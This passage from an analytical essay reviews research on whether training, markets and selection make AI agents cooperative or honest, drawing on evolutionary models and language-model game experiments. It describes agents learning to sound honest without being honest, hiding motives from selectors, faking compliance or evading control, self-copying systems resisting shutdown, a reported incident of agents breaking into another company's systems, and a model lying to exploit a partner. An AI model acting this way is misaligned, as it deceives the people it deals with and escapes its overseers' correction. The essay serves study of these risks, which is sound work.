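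These differences could make artificial agents more transparent than people, but they leave agents without some of the signs that people rely on now. Artificial agents may also be better at estimating the risk of discovery, which would weaken Baumard and colleagues' argument that honesty is a better strategy than calculating when to cheat. Whether agents benefit from being sincere will depend largely on whether methods for testing and inspecting them improve faster than their ability to appear trustworthy.

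### Adopting a value to win trust

If such methods became reliable, an agent might have a reason to change its own values. Agents normally have reason to protect their final goals from change, but Bostrom makes an exception for cases where others can see an agent's goals and use them to decide how to treat it.

Suppose the pi-calculating agent could gain much more computing time through a partnership that requires it to deliver its side of the bargain last. The partner refuses because it can see that the agent will have no reason to deliver after getting the computing time and would break any promise to do so. The agent can solve the problem by adopting a final goal of honoring earlier commitments and letting the partner verify the change. People sometimes do something similar. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child without especially liking children, and expects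 to come to value the child for its own sake.

This exception is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, and its conditions are demanding. The agent must be able to change its goals, and its partner must be able to check the goal itself. If the partner can check only how the agent behaves during an inspection, the agent can behave well then and still be free to cheat afterward.

Seeing an agent's present intention is not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why anyone should expect a player to carry out a visible intention when it would benefit from ignoring it. Transparent agents may do better if they can bind themselves irrevocably to a rule instead of reconsidering each time. An agent that can rewrite itself therefore needs a new goal that will also survive the next rewrite. A goal of keeping promises would give it some protection, since an agent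 that wants to keep its promises has a reason not to remove that goal.

Current language models do not choose their final goals in this way. Developers shape those goals through training, so a developer would have to train a model to have the promise-keeping goal and persuade customers that it does. Agents that can openly change their own goals might do so mainly when dealing with one another. Bostrom suggests that they could enforce deals among themselves this way, and they might be able to verify each other's goals long before an ordinary buyer could.

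Partners also have no reason to demand more than they need. A business partner needs to know that the agent will deliver on time and may not care how it treats anyone else. With only a final goal of keeping its promises, the dealer's agent would tell the emigrating buyer about the crack if the listing had guaranteed a sound frame. If the listing hadn't mentioned the frame, the agent could keep quiet without breaking its word.

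## What training rewards, compared with natural selection

Natural selection gave many people a conscience, although the process doesn't aim at kindness. Training an AI agent also strengthens whatever leads to success, so it might have a similar effect. Whether it does depends on how similar the two processes are, and especially on whether an agent's motives affect its success.

### What varies, what lasts and who judges

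The bicycle dealer's agent is a product of both training and the market, and each differs from natural selection.

| | Natural selection | Training by reward | The market |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Inherited traits | One model's attempts at a task | Finished models |
| What lasts | Genes whose bearers leave offspring | Changes to the network that raise its score | Models that people keep using, and designs that rivals copy |
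| Who judges | Nobody | Human graders, other models or a scoring program | Developers, customers and regulators |
| How motives can matter | Through conduct, and through signs that partners can read | Through conduct, and through how easily a network learns them | Through conduct, and through inspection where it works |

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares natural selection with two faster processes. In Lamarckian evolution, which is closer to training than natural selection is, individuals learn during their lives and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also produce variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Natural selection can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior starts out rare, because it can only spread what some individual already does. In the model, learning removes that limit, and searching among variants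 speeds up adaptation further.

Lo and Zhao prove that when the score measures the wrong thing, more search only brings agents to the wrong behavior sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. If graders mark the dealer's agent on how honest its messages sound, it will quickly learn to sound honest, whether or not it is. Natural selection has no separate score that could be wrong, so a bird that only appears to feed its chicks will have no grandchildren, because the chicks will starve.

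Neither training nor natural selection acts on motives directly, and graders lack the signs that help people judge one another's motives. But training may produce some motives more easily than others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that networks may more readily develop motives that take less reasoning to act on. By that standard, an agent that simply wants buyers to know about faults has an advantage over one that must first work out whether honesty serves a distant goal. A narrow habit of mentioning worn brakes needs even less reasoning. But a vast number of long-term goals would each give an agent a reason to do well in training, which makes strategic cooperation more likely.

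Varied training discourages narrow habits. When an agent meets a task its habits don't cover but can see what would score well, training strengthens whatever broader motive led it to the right answer. The essay makes this argument about reward-seeking and scheming, but concern for buyers is also broad enough to help, as long as acting on it scores well. If dishonesty sometimes scores higher, an agent that cares about buyers will do worse in training than one that cares about the score.

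Training could also turn reward from a means into an end. Suppose a strategic agent has a hidden goal that never gives it a reason to do anything in training except score highly. The essay suggests that the agent's unused tendencies might fade, leaving it wanting reward for its own sake. Evolution similarly made parents love their children, but the agent's new final goal would be reward rather than anyone's welfare.

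### Why a population divides its bets

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model how selection affects an agent whose task conflicts with a rule of conduct. They consider a lineage, a population of copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy chooses between a task action, such as closing a sale, and a conduct action, such as disclosing a fault that will lose the sale. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that chose the rewarded action leaves a fixed number of copies in the next generation, and the others leave none.

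In the main example, the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations and the conduct action in 20%. A single copy does best by always taking the task action, which succeeds 80% of the time. A copy that takes it with probability 0.8 succeeds 68% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But a lineage that divides its copies 80/20 between the two actions outgrows all others in the long run.

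To see why, suppose that each successful copy leaves two copies and that, over ten generations, there are eight rewards for the task and two for conduct. A lineage that starts with 1,000 copies would then change as follows.

| Share taking the task action | Growth when the task pays | Growth when conduct pays | Copies after ten generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 99% | × 1.98 | × 0.02 | 94 |
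| 80% | × 1.6 | × 0.4 | 6,872 |
| 50% | × 1 | × 1 | 1,000 |

A lineage that commits every copy to the task doubles each generation until conduct is first rewarded, which happens in the fifth generation on average. The lineage then goes extinct, however large it has grown. A lineage that commits every copy to conduct goes extinct even sooner on average, because the task is rewarded more often.

The general formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. If a share *f* of the copies takes the task action and each successful copy leaves *m* copies, the long-run growth rate is

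ln *m* + 0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when 0.8/*f* = 0.2/(1 − *f*), so *f* = 0.8. A lineage that splits 50/50 loses

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19

per generation, whatever the value of *m*. It falls behind the 80/20 lineage by about 18% each generation, and after ten generations it is about 15% as large, as in the table.

The best share always equals how often the environment rewards the task. If people never reward breaking a certain rule, the fastest-growing lineage never breaks it. If people are divided, the lineage breaks the rule as often as they reward breaking it.

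### Three ways to handle the conflict

Designers rarely know these frequencies in advance. Brennan and colleagues compare three policies in a simulated environment with 144 types of situation, which differ in how much the task and the rule matter. Each is rated on a scale from 0.25 to 3. When the rule's importance is below 2, people weigh it against the task's. When it is 2 or above, as in 60 of the 144 types, they never reward breaking the rule.

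A task-only policy always completes the task, and its lineage lasts 1.6 generations on average. But it is the best possible policy in a sandbox, a test environment where a program checks only whether the agent finished the task. Brennan and colleagues use this to interpret a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tasks with a single measure of success. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident does not show how the agents came to behave this way. Some agents refused to take part or helped others for no benefit.

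A fixed-weight policy balances the task against the rule, using weights that the designer sets once. In the simulation, the best weights make the probability of the task action

1/(1 + e^−(2.18*t* − 2.98*c*)),

where *t* is how much the task matters and *c* how much the rule does. Take a rule with *c* = 2.5, which people never want the agent to break. By this formula, the agent breaks it about 0.5% of the time when *t* is 1, 29% when *t* is 3 and 97% when *t* is 5. A valuable enough sale can therefore buy off any rule. The designer could prevent this by giving the task no weight, but then the agent would take the task action at most half the time, even where people almost always want it.

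A learned policy counts how often people have rewarded each action in each situation. If they have rewarded the task in *k* of *n* encounters, it takes the task action, which breaks the rule, with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). It therefore breaks the rule half the time in a situation it has never encountered, and 1% of the time after 98 encounters in which people never rewarded the task, however valuable the sale is. After 20,000 generations, or about 139 encounters with each situation, this policy loses 0.005 in growth per generation, compared with 0.074 for the best fixed weights. But it still broke the rule more often than the fixed weights did in 20 of the 60 situations where people never wanted it broken.

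Brennan and colleagues call this learning "socialization" when people supply the rewards. The term implies too much, because the policy records rewards separately for each situation and has no basis for choosing in a new one. That makes it a good model of a context-bound habit. An agent could instead draw on its experience of similar situations, but it would need to recognize which ones are similar.

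Natural selection can produce the same pattern without any learning. Suppose a population starts with many lineages, each with a fixed split, and every split is equally common. As the better-suited lineages grow, the population's average behavior follows exactly the same counting formula. Average behavior alone therefore may not show whether individual agents have learned or selection has changed which agents exist.

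### How later training undoes socialization

An agent may learn a rule from people and later enter a sandbox that rewards only finished tasks. If it has met a situation *h* times among people, who never rewarded breaking the rule, and then *n* times in the sandbox, it breaks the rule with probability (*n* + 1)/(*h* + *n* + 2). The table assumes that an evaluator checks one copy at each encounter.

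| Encounters among people | Sandbox encounters before half the copies break the rule | Sandbox encounters before the evaluator has probably seen a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

Increasing socialization a hundredfold makes the agent's general tendency a hundred times harder to reverse, but delays the first violation less than tenfold. The delay is even shorter when many copies run at once. With 1,000 encounters among people and 100 copies under observation, the evaluator will probably see a violation by the fourth sandbox encounter.

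These figures also depend on the agent never forgetting. If each new reward instead moves it a tenth of the way toward the latest lesson, seven sandbox encounters are enough to reverse its tendency, however long people had trained it. Without forgetting, sandbox training is also slow to undo: an agent that has spent 100 encounters in the sandbox breaks the rule 99% of the time, and needs about 100 encounters with people to bring that down to 50%.

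A designer could build in an absolute ban instead. Over 139 encounters with a situation where people never reward a violation, a learner that starts from even odds breaks the rule 4.5 times on average, while an agent with a ban never does. But an agent with a ban cannot correct its designer's mistake. If people want the task done 5% of the time, a lineage with the ban dies out after an average of 20 encounters.

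### What small neural networks learned

Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. Some learned to predict which action people would reward, and others learned from rewards for their own actions through REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. Networks of each kind trained on either their newest observation alone or their whole history. After 20,000 generations among people, the networks spent 3,000 generations in a sandbox.

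| Network | Growth lost per generation after training among people | Chance of breaking a firm rule after the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts rewards, whole history | 0.0011 | 12% |
| Predicts rewards, newest observation | 0.13 | Over 99% |
| REINFORCE, whole history | 1.1 | Almost 0% |
| REINFORCE, newest observation | 1.3 | 100% |

Only the network that predicted rewards from its whole history came close to matching people's choices. The REINFORCE networks moved toward always taking the action people rewarded more often. Always taking that action is best for a single copy but, in this model, disastrous for a lineage. Since developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, we shouldn't expect a real agent to divide its choices 80/20 just because people do.

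The REINFORCE network with a full history followed the firm rules throughout the sandbox, probably because its records still held more rewards for conduct than for the task. But when the task mattered twice as much as it ever had in training, this network broke a firm rule 69% of the time, compared with 9% for the equivalent network that predicted rewards. The researchers also gave a predicting network an extra signal marking the situations with firm rules, which raised its rate of rule-breaking outside its training range from 8% to 43%. These networks are tiny, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often it happens in language models.

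### What the model leaves out

The 80/20 result requires every copy to face the same verdict, which is realistic if one platform sets the policy for all of an agent's copies. But if thousands of buyers judge their own sellers independently, 80% of the copies that take the task action succeed in every generation, so a lineage that always takes it grows fastest. If all copies share a verdict half the time and are judged independently otherwise, the fastest-growing lineage takes the task action 88% of the time.

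Failure must also leave no copies. If copies that break the rule when good conduct pays still leave a tenth as many copies as those that keep it, the best share of rule-breaking rises to 89%. If they leave a fifth as many, the best policy is to break the rule every time. Mild or scattered punishment can favor an agent that never behaves well, even though people reward good conduct a fifth of the time.

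The model also assumes that reward frequencies stay constant and that agents cannot manipulate the people or programs that judge them. An agent has only two options, so it can't ask the dealer what to do. The model also treats whatever people reward as the right answer, so if customers reward pressure selling with their money, socialization will teach it.

Even where all the assumptions hold, selection "acts only on what the agent does", as Brennan and colleagues note. Lineages with different motives would grow equally fast if they disclosed faults equally often. The model can therefore explain why cooperative behavior spreads and how long it lasts, but it can't show whether that behavior comes from a prosocial value.

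### Wild animals or domestic ones

Market selection might favor worse behavior than developers intend. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, examines an argument that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks made in 2023. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them spread. AI systems meet all three, since new systems build on old ones and people copy some more than others. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and it produces altruism only in special circumstances, such as kinship or reciprocity. Hendrycks thinks these circumstances are unlikely to hold between people and far more capable machines. He expects competition to lead companies and governments to adopt agents that deceive, seek power and "follow weak moral constraints".

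This could happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose one bicycle dealer tells its agent never to hide a fault, while a rival tells its agent never to get caught hiding one. If buyers can't tell the two agents apart, the rival earns more and other dealers copy its agent.

Boudry and Friederich reply that the three conditions are too weak to support the conclusion, because dog breeding meets them as well. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Animals are domestic when people control their reproduction, and by this standard current AI is domestic, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. AI development also differs from wild evolution because companies borrow ideas from one another, which tangles lines of descent, and because engineers can make large planned changes instead of waiting for small random ones.

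This is a good answer to the claim that competition alone makes AI selfish. It doesn't show that AI will be kind, because how gentle a domesticated system is depends on what its breeders want. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. A dealer who cares only about this month's sales may choose an agent that pressures buyers.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Strict regulation helped make nuclear power one of the safest sources of energy. Airlines compete on their safety records, and an airline that neglects safety can go bankrupt after a disaster. But passengers hear about crashes, while a buyer whose frame breaks months later may never learn that the seller's agent knew about the crack. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its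 workings are obscure. They also observe that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, although some of their experiments produced poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with breeding is less reassuring about motives. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". A dog's friendliness is fairly visible, and the dog does not know what the breeder is looking for, but an advanced AI agent might know what it is being selected for and hide any motive that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent would do this only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arose. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary account, but a flawed training score could produce the selfish motive, and domestication would then fail to remove it. Boudry and Friederich accept that such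 an agent could be catastrophic, and say only that natural selection would not be the cause.

Selecting helpful AI systems also takes effort, and people who contributed nothing may benefit. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that can use some of their resources to help people. If this help benefits everyone, including people who support selfish systems, the helpful systems gain no advantage over their rivals. They gain one if people direct their support to the systems that helped, for example by restoring those first after a failure. But someone has to find out which systems helped, and anyone can leave that work to others, as when each bicycle buyer hopes other buyers will spend an afternoon testing the agents.

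In this model, if people judge imperfectly, only moderate penalties favor real compliance. Weak penalties leave selfish behavior advantageous, while very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading control more advantageous than complying.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing power over many generations, selection would favor those that sought dominance and resisted being switched off. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. Intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of evolving as wild animals do, but either way people would no longer be choosing which traits to keep. Lo and Zhao find that helpful behavior established through human control gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people's support continues to favor it.

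## Experiments that train language models in social games

The networks that Brennan and colleagues trained were tiny and had read no human text. A language model has already learned much about how people cooperate before researchers reward its moves in a game, so it provides a better test of what agents learn from success. The outcome depends above all on what researchers reward. If they reward an agent only for its own points, any cooperation must come from pursuing success. If they reward it for helping others, or train it to imitate a helpful model, they can test how far the cooperation generalizes, but not whether the agent would have learned it from pursuing success.

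### Agents that play for their own points

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves in three two-player games:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompts called the moves A and B so that the models could not simply recall a famous game.
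- Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see these values. Each player claims a number of items, and if the claims exceed the supply, the players get shares in proportion to what they claimed.
- Trust-and-Split, in which they divide coins. Each player holds a private rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes a coin worth 10 instead of 1. The players each send one message before they make their claims, so they can reveal their hands or lie about them.

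In the two dividing games, both players do best over time if each item goes to whoever values it more. The researchers trained the agents with a standard form of reinforcement learning that rewarded each agent only for its own points. Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them were more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins.

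This happens because each agent learns as if its partner's behavior were fixed. If the partner does not yet punish defection, defecting earns more, so both agents gradually learn to defect and keep doing so.

Piche and colleagues also rewarded agents for the two players' combined points. In Trust-and-Split, these agents earned 49.9 points a round with each other, compared with 27.5 for two greedy agents. But a greedy agent could exploit them, earning 50.6 points a round while the cooperative agent earned 17.5.

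### How Advantage Alignment works

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) developed a training method that accounts for how an agent's partner learns. They assume that the partner tries to maximize its own total reward and chooses a move more often when it expects more reward from that move. The agent can then influence its partner by changing how much reward the partner's moves bring.

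The method uses each player's advantage, which is how much better the player does after a given pair of moves than it does on average from the same position. The agent's advantage in round *t* is written *A*₁(*t*), and the partner's is *A*₂(*t*). Ordinary training makes the agent's move more likely if *A*₁(*t*) is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that the partner made a move in an earlier round *k* that left the agent better off than usual, so *A*₁(*k*) is positive. The agent would benefit if the partner made such moves more often. The partner will do so if they pay, and the agent can make them pay by treating the partner well afterward, which makes *A*₂(*t*) positive in a later round. The product of *A*₁(*k*) and *A*₂(*t*) therefore measures how far the agent's present move encourages behavior that suits it. Adding up these products for all earlier rounds gives the new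 training signal:

*A*₁(*t*) + *βγS*(*t*)*A*₂(*t*), where *S*(*t*) = *γA*₁(*t* − 1) + *γ*²*A*₁(*t* − 2) + …

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives recent rounds more weight, and *β* sets how much the partner's response counts. The added term has four cases.

| How the agent has done recently | What its move does to the partner | Effect of the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Better than average | Helps | Makes the move more likely |
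| Better than average | Hurts | Makes the move less likely |
| Worse than average | Helps | Makes the move less likely |
| Worse than average | Hurts | Makes the move more likely |

For example, suppose that cooperating now would give the agent an advantage of −1 and the partner an advantage of 3. Ordinary training makes cooperation less likely, whatever the partner did before. With the new term, the agent learns to reciprocate. Suppose *β* and *γ* are 1 and only the last round counts. If the partner cooperated in that round and gave the agent an advantage of 2, the signal is −1 + 2 × 3 = 5, and cooperation becomes more likely. If the partner defected and the agent's advantage was −2, the signal is −1 − 2 × 3 = −7, and cooperation becomes less likely.

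Small networks that Duque and colleagues trained on a 16-round prisoner's dilemma consistently learned something close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. The researchers also proved that the added term has no effect when each player's strategy is already the best reply to the other's. That includes the case where both always defect, so the method does not guarantee an escape from mutual defection.

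### Reciprocity without generosity

Piche and colleagues adapted the method to a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and repeated the training eight times for each game. They also had the agent play earlier versions of itself so that it wouldn't adapt only to its own latest habits. The table gives average points per round, with the first-named agent's score first.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
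|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and unconditional cooperator | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Unconditional cooperator and greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The agents cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, they averaged 2.96 points out of the 3 that steady cooperation earns. When the researchers removed the added term, the average fell to 1.

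The agents also took advantage of partners who never retaliated. This is partly because two of the eight runs became greedy. But if those two runs played Split No-Comm like ordinary greedy agents, the other six still took about 131 points and left the unconditional cooperator about 114. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also exploited defenseless partners. The reward gives no weight to the partner's welfare for its own sake, since the partner's advantage matters only as a way of influencing what the partner does next. A bicycle dealer's agent with this disposition would treat buyers who never complain less fairly than buyers who might.

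In a further test, the most relevant one for an agent that learns among people, Piche and colleagues trained a new agent by the ordinary method, rewarding it only for its own points, against a partner that did not change. The new agent learned within about 50 training steps to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to reason only briefly. It sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore have the coins, and the larger model gave in. When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate.

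An agent that pursues success can learn to cooperate when its partners repay cooperation and punish greed, as many people do. But the same training produced an agent that swindled a gullible partner. Judging by its reward, the new agent cared no more about one partner than the other.

The method needs the partner's rewards during training, though not afterward, and a developer can't look up how much a real buyer gained from a sale. With the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced garbled text.

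### Rewarding moral conduct

An earlier paper, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025; first posted October 2024), compared game payoffs with explicitly moral rewards. The researchers trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program that played tit-for-tat. A player earned 4 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited.

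| What earned reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own points | To defect |
| Nothing, but with a fine of 3 for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated | To cooperate in general, and almost never defect against a cooperator |
| Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Its own points, with the same fine | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding defection against a cooperator |

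The model that played for its own points earned fewer than it could have by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, while constant cooperation earns 3 every round. Piche and colleagues' new agent did learn to cooperate with a partner who reciprocates. The two studies used different models, games and training methods, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But a reciprocating partner is evidently not always enough to make an agent cooperate, and the agent also has to learn that its present move affects its later rewards.

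Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four other games, with new names for the moves. The model trained with the fine alone still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model rewarded for the players' combined points cooperated nearly all the time, even in a game where the players would have earned more in total by defecting. A model that had learned to care about the total should have defected there. In the training game, cooperating always produced the highest total, so a model that cared about the total would have earned the same reward as one that cooperated out of habit.

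Other tests suggest that the models learned a habit tied to context. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two original move names, the model's behavior changed, because it had learned partly to respond to the words themselves. When the same words appeared in unrelated prompts with no payoffs, the models often chose as they had in the game. Further training could also replace a selfish habit. Models that spent the first half of their training on their own points and the second half on a moral reward ended up playing much like those that had received only the moral reward.

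*Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports wider transfer. Language models received explicit moral rewards in purely numerical games with no moral language. This training reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content. It worked only when the models trained on repeated public goods games that suited their level of ability. Training on reciprocity between pairs of players did not transfer.

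In a public goods game, each player can keep money or put it into a pool that grows and is then split equally among all players. Suppose four players have $10 each and the pool doubles. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20. If one player keeps the $10, that player ends up with $25 and the others with $15. Transfer plausibly differs because an agent with a single partner can do well by copying the partner's last move, while a contribution to a group affects everyone, including players who gave nothing. Learning to contribute may therefore require something closer to a general rule against harming others.

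The result is encouraging for developers who want to teach cooperation, but it gives less support to the idea that ordinary success would teach it. The training rewarded moral behavior from the start, and 35% is the largest reduction, not the typical one. A bicycle dealer's business also consists mostly of dealings between two parties, and what the models learned in two-player games did not transfer.

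### Learning from examples and advice

Models can also learn to cooperate by imitation. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a "seed agent" to persuade its teammates in the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team discusses what to do and then votes. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for more, including the last, which counts tenfold.

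Kimi-K2, a larger model, played 10,000 games to generate training examples. The researchers kept only those in which it chose to cooperate and gave principled reasons based on everyone's welfare, and discarded arguments for retaliation. They then trained Qwen3-14B to reproduce this reasoning and dialogue. Placing one trained copy, called a seed, among four ordinary copies raised the team's cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% in scenarios new to the seed. A team of only seeds cooperated 95.6% of the time. Five copies trained on general reasoning examples cooperated only 31% of the time, so the improvement depended on the content of the training examples.

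The seed worked mainly by arguing. When it could only state how it would vote, cooperation fell to 38%. Some of the effect remained after the researchers replaced three seeds with ordinary agents. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, though the remaining agents could still see the previous round's result, which the seeds had helped to produce. A seed trained to argue for defection had the opposite effect, cutting cooperation among Llama agents from 62% to 13%.

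Hsing and colleagues next put the cooperative model into Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Each agent uses up one faster than the other, so it has to trade. After two agents agree on a trade, either can break the agreement. The researchers ran one population of trained models and one of untrained models, and told every agent in both to behave as an exploiter.

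| Outcome | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a completed trade | 91.5% | 21.6% |
| Agents that avoided starvation | 85% | 13% |
| Average lifespan, in steps | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Average wealth at death | 144.6 | 47.5 |

The training transferred impressively from group debate to private trade, despite instructions that pushed the other way. This doesn't show that the agents cared about one another, because completing trades also kept them alive. An intelligent exploiter trying to get rich in Sugarscape would also have honored most of its bargains. Hsing and colleagues think the training instilled a disposition that changes an agent's beliefs, and they point out that the trained agents came to describe themselves as less selfish. But those self-descriptions shifted by only 0.046 on a scale from −1 to 1.

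The seeds also had much less influence on others in Sugarscape than in team debates. Encounters between neutral agents led to a trade 34.8% of the time when the population had no seeds and 38.2% of the time when seeds made up half of it.

Experience can also discourage cooperation, even without any change to the model. In Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, groups of four language models played a series of games, starting with three-round prisoner's dilemmas, where defection is the rational choice in theory. They then played a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. After each game in the series, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic advice, which the researchers added to the players' next prompt.

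Groups that took the full course earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 that groups earned without any preparation. Many agents had concluded that cooperation was hopeless. One decided to defect from the first round because mutual defection had dominated an earlier game, even though the new game was longer and allowed punishment. This "learned pessimism" appeared in 62% of the reasoning that Madmoun and Lahlou examined. When they replaced the advice with neutral remarks such as "Consider your options carefully", it appeared in less than 5%, and average earnings rose to 251.1 tokens. But they report a cooperation rate of zero with either kind of advice, so the higher earnings are not clear evidence of more cooperation.

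Agents that keep notes on past interactions could have the same problem. If the dealer's agent spent its first month among fraudsters, its notes might lead it to treat honest buyers as cheats.

### Social skill as a separate target

To succeed among people, an agent must also understand and influence them, and researchers can reward these skills directly. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) used games in which some players have secret roles. In Werewolf, for example, the villagers try to identify the hidden werewolves through discussion and vote them out.

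Rewarding a model only for winning gave unreliable results. In Avalon, where hidden traitors try to sabotage a team's missions, the average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, where 1 means winning every game. In Werewolf, it reached 0.88 at one point but ended at about 0.38. A win or loss depends on many statements, votes and other players' mistakes, so it is hard to tell from the result which action helped.

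The reward for winning worked better for one role in Avalon, the Assassin. If the traitors fail to sabotage enough missions, the Assassin can still win the game for them by identifying a player called Merlin. A model that always played this role improved steadily. It learned to give brief, agreeable replies during the discussion and focus on the final guess, so in the discussion alone it would have looked like a pleasant and rather passive teammate.

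Zhang and colleagues got clearer improvements when they rewarded particular social skills. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying which side each Avalon player was on rose from about 55% to 78%. They also trained models to play the Minion in a short version of Werewolf. The Minion knows who the werewolf is and tries to get the others to vote for someone innocent. For one of these models, DeepSeek-7B, training raised the share of votes that went to its chosen victim by 28.7 percentage points and its side's win rate by 48 points.

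Finally, the researchers trained every player on one side together, rewarding them for identifying roles and steering votes. In six-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, although winning was not the main source of reward. A team trained on the nine-player version won 72% to 96% of its games against nine opposing models.

These results bear on Railton's claim that moral sensitivity grows out of the ability to understand other people. The models became much better at understanding people, and developers could direct this skill toward helping a team or framing an innocent player. But a model that lies as the Minion is following the rules of a game, as a kind person might, so its lies are not evidence of bad character. The study shows that social skill can improve without any reward for concern for others, but it did not test whether such concern changed.

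### How much comes from human text?

All these models had been trained on human writing and had undergone some post-training before the experiments began. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two by comparing three versions of each of seven open models. The base version had only learned to predict text. The fine-tuned version had also learned to imitate examples of good responses, and the aligned version had been trained further on preferences or rewards. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

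Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see up to 40 past rounds. The table gives the average cooperation rate in five games, across four payoff settings in each.

| Game | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a public good | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Hold back from using up a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Pay to give others a benefit | 54% | 14% | 10% |
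| Volunteer when one volunteer is enough | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Join a project that needs enough participants | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Some of the base models' cooperation may have had little to do with the games, so the results are weaker evidence than they first seem that human text makes models cooperative and post-training undoes this. In the giving game, the base models gave about 54% of the time whether each point they gave up brought the others 2.4 points in total or only 1.1, which is almost what random choice would produce. Random choice can't explain the 76% and 87% in the last two games, so training on human text probably does make models somewhat cooperative, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

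In all five games, post-training made cooperation fall more steeply as it required a greater sacrifice or brought a smaller benefit. Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of 2 also reduced cooperation more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Averaged over six games, the drop was about 8 percentage points in the fine-tuned versions and 11 in the aligned versions, compared with about 1 in the base versions. One possible reason is that a model stops cooperating after its partner defects, the partner sees this and stops too, and neither starts again.

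Most of this change appeared after the models were trained to imitate good responses and before any training by reward, so reinforcement learning did not cause all of it. Later training can raise cooperation again, as a round of reinforcement learning for following instructions did in one model that Liu and colleagues tracked through seven stages.

Another test helps to distinguish strategic cooperation from cooperation out of habit or values. The models received identical records of past play and were told either that the current round was the last or that another would follow with 99% probability. A purely strategic player has no reason to contribute to a public good in the last round, but on average the models contributed 73.7% of the time in the last round and 73.2% when the game was likely to continue. In the shared-resource game, however, they showed more restraint when more rounds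 were likely, by 6 points in the base versions, 14 in the fine-tuned versions and 25 in the aligned versions. Post-training seems to have made cooperation in that game more strategic, while contributions to the public good look more like a habit or a value.

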